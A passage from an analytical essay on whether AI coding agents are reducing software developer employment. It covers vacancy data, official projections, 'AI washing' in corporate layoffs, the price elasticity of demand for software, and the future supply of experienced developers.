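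They also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained ground in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. We would expect this if models lack access to what people have never written down. But it would also happen if employers trusted experienced people more to check AI's work, so the finding doesn't show which limit matters.

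### Vacancies and official projections

Vacancies respond to changes in demand faster than employment does, but developer vacancies had an unusual boom and bust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025) shows that software was the only field where vacancies more than doubled in 2022. By February 2025, the job site Indeed listed about 35% fewer software jobs than five years earlier.

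Software vacancies then recovered somewhat. Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab, reported in July 2026 that US software vacancies had grown by almost 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, while vacancies overall had fallen by 7%. Demand for developers therefore rose just as agents became much more capable, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that better agents simply replace developers. But software vacancies were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and senior jobs made up 71% of the increase over the most recent year.

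The recovery may already have stalled at technology companies. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reports that engineering vacancies at more than 9,000 of them worldwide grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. A separate dataset shows that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the peak in 2022. Hiring can fall without the number of engineers falling, because companies have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave. Hiring is also weak in general. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, though unemployment was only 4.0% (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

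Vacancies for product managers, who spend much of their time deciding what to build, have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. One would expect this if skill at deciding what to build were becoming scarcer relative to coding skill, but the difference is small, and Rachitsky's figures show that companies haven't increased the number of product managers they hire.

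Official forecasts still show growth in software developer jobs, but each forecast is lower than the last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) projected 17.9% more software developers over the decade from 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projected 15.8% for the decade from 2024, and its newest projection is 10% for the decade from 2025, compared with 3% for all occupations. Wagedex, which republishes official data, gives a fall of 7.3% for computer programmers. These projections are of limited use if AI keeps improving quickly, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will progress at its historical rate, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

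### Is AI an excuse for layoffs?

Several companies have announced large layoffs and cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss three cases from 2026 and call this "AI washing", meaning that companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons.

In February the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams, and pointed to improvements in models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who was offered a 75% pay rise to stay and turned it down, reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

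Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many roles, whereas cuts caused by AI would probably have fallen on programmers across the company.

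In May, Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management and too many jobs coordinating other people's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that Block and Snap had reasons other than AI to cut jobs. AI may still have played a part, since a company under pressure may find it easier to cut staff if it thinks agents can do some of their work. Intuit denied that its cuts were connected to AI, so it isn't an example of a company using AI as an excuse.

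Surveys suggest that employers often exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. In another, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. The 21% may have been sincere. If so, AI did lead to job losses, but because of what executives expected it to do. They may have to rehire if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

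Since March 2025, New York has required companies filing notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had done so. Its notice covered 46 of roughly 25,000 workers, or about 0.2%.

These notices are some evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI, but companies have reasons to leave the box empty. An executive may want investors to think that AI is making the company efficient, yet not want to tell the government that it is replacing people, so what the company tells either of them isn't very reliable. The notices also can't show the main change in the payroll data, because companies don't have to report beginners they never hired.

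### Would people buy enough extra software?

Even if each piece of software needs less human work, total work may not fall, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose the agency charges the kitchenware shop and its neighbours £4,000 for a feature that takes 40 hours, and sells ten a year, for a total of 400 hours of work. If AI halves both the hours and the price, the agency needs to sell 20 features a year to keep its developers equally busy.

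Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*, ε. If the elasticity is constant and the price halves, customers buy 2^ε times as much. Since each feature takes half the time, total hours change by a factor of 2^(ε − 1):

| Elasticity (ε) | Features sold | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 283 |
| 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 566 |

This assumes the price falls as much as the hours do. If the agency keeps some of the saving and spends some of it on AI, the price might fall by only a quarter. Sales would still have to double, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4.

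Total hours can also fall while the need for judgement grows. Suppose 10 of the original 40 hours per feature went on deciding and checking and 30 on coding, and agents reduce the coding to 10 hours. If sales rise from 10 features to 15, total work falls from 400 hours to 300, but deciding and checking rises from 100 hours to 150. The agency might then dismiss a junior coder and hire an experienced designer. The employment data shows a similar pattern, though other causes could also produce it. If agents later reduce the time spent deciding and checking too, the agency will need even more sales to keep people busy.

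Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity of demand for software. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is high, because US programmer employment grew from almost nothing in about 1950 to millions today while software became far cheaper to make. They contrast this with farming, where machines greatly reduced employment because people can eat only so much. The history is encouraging, but computers also became cheaper and much more useful over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from cheaper software. Crane and Soto think it is unclear whether demand is elastic, but more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

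In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss gives several reasons for assuming unlimited demand. One, which is plausible, is that dentists and schools have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones. Another is that developers wouldn't otherwise be so well paid. That doesn't follow, because high pay shows that developers are scarce at today's prices but doesn't show how much more software people would buy if it cost half as much.

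The number of new consumer apps has risen much faster than people's use of them, which is a discouraging sign for demand. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that apps compete for limited attention, whereas businesses still have many processes that software could handle. Most developers work outside software companies, and software publishers employ only about 10% of them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes a company that had wanted its own software for most of its existence and can now afford it. The writer expects large software teams to keep shrinking while many such companies start hiring, but one company's experience can't show which effect will be larger.

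Bank tellers are a useful precedent. Cash machines took over much of their work from about 1980, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers stayed roughly the same. As a baseline, Crane and Soto calculate that the number would have grown dramatically if tellers had remained a constant share of bank staff. Coders' employment since 2022 looks similar so far, as it has grown modestly but by much less than the equivalent baseline.

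### Where will experienced developers come from?

Companies used to train developers by giving beginners small, well-defined tasks. Beginners wrote mediocre code, senior colleagues corrected it, and after about ten years, Voss writes, the beginners became senior developers themselves. Agents now do the small tasks. If companies stop hiring beginners as a result, they may eventually run out of people who can judge what the agents produce.

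The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a city has 1,000 experienced developers, 40 retire each year, and 40 people who started ten years earlier take their place. If companies start hiring a quarter fewer beginners today, the city will still have 1,000 experienced developers in ten years. After that, only 30 people a year replace the 40 who retire, and in another ten years the city has 900. Employers who notice the shortage then will need another decade to train more. Even employers who foresee the problem have little reason to fix it alone, because a competitor can hire the people they train.

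Fewer students are also choosing computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to college data from the National Student Clearinghouse reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. This is plausible, especially since Voss reports that 6.1% of computer science graduates are unemployed, but the enrolment figures don't record students' reasons. The subject had also been growing unusually fast, so some of the fall may be a correction. With fewer graduates, each may find a first job more easily, but there will be fewer of them to become experienced developers.

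If models can make most design and security decisions well by 2036, a city with 900 experienced developers may have more than enough. But companies have to decide whether to train people now, before they know how good models will become. Even if models are usually right, whoever is responsible for a system still has to understand it well enough to refuse a release.

According to Voss, Salesforce hired no engineers in its last financial year, while IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and redesigning the jobs around talking to customers and writing specifications. In such a job at the agency, a beginner could interview the shop's manager about refunds, have an agent build the button, and then study the complaints. This would teach the beginner a lot about what businesses need, but it may be a worse way to learn to recognise dangerous code, which developers have traditionally learned by writing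 some and having to repair it.
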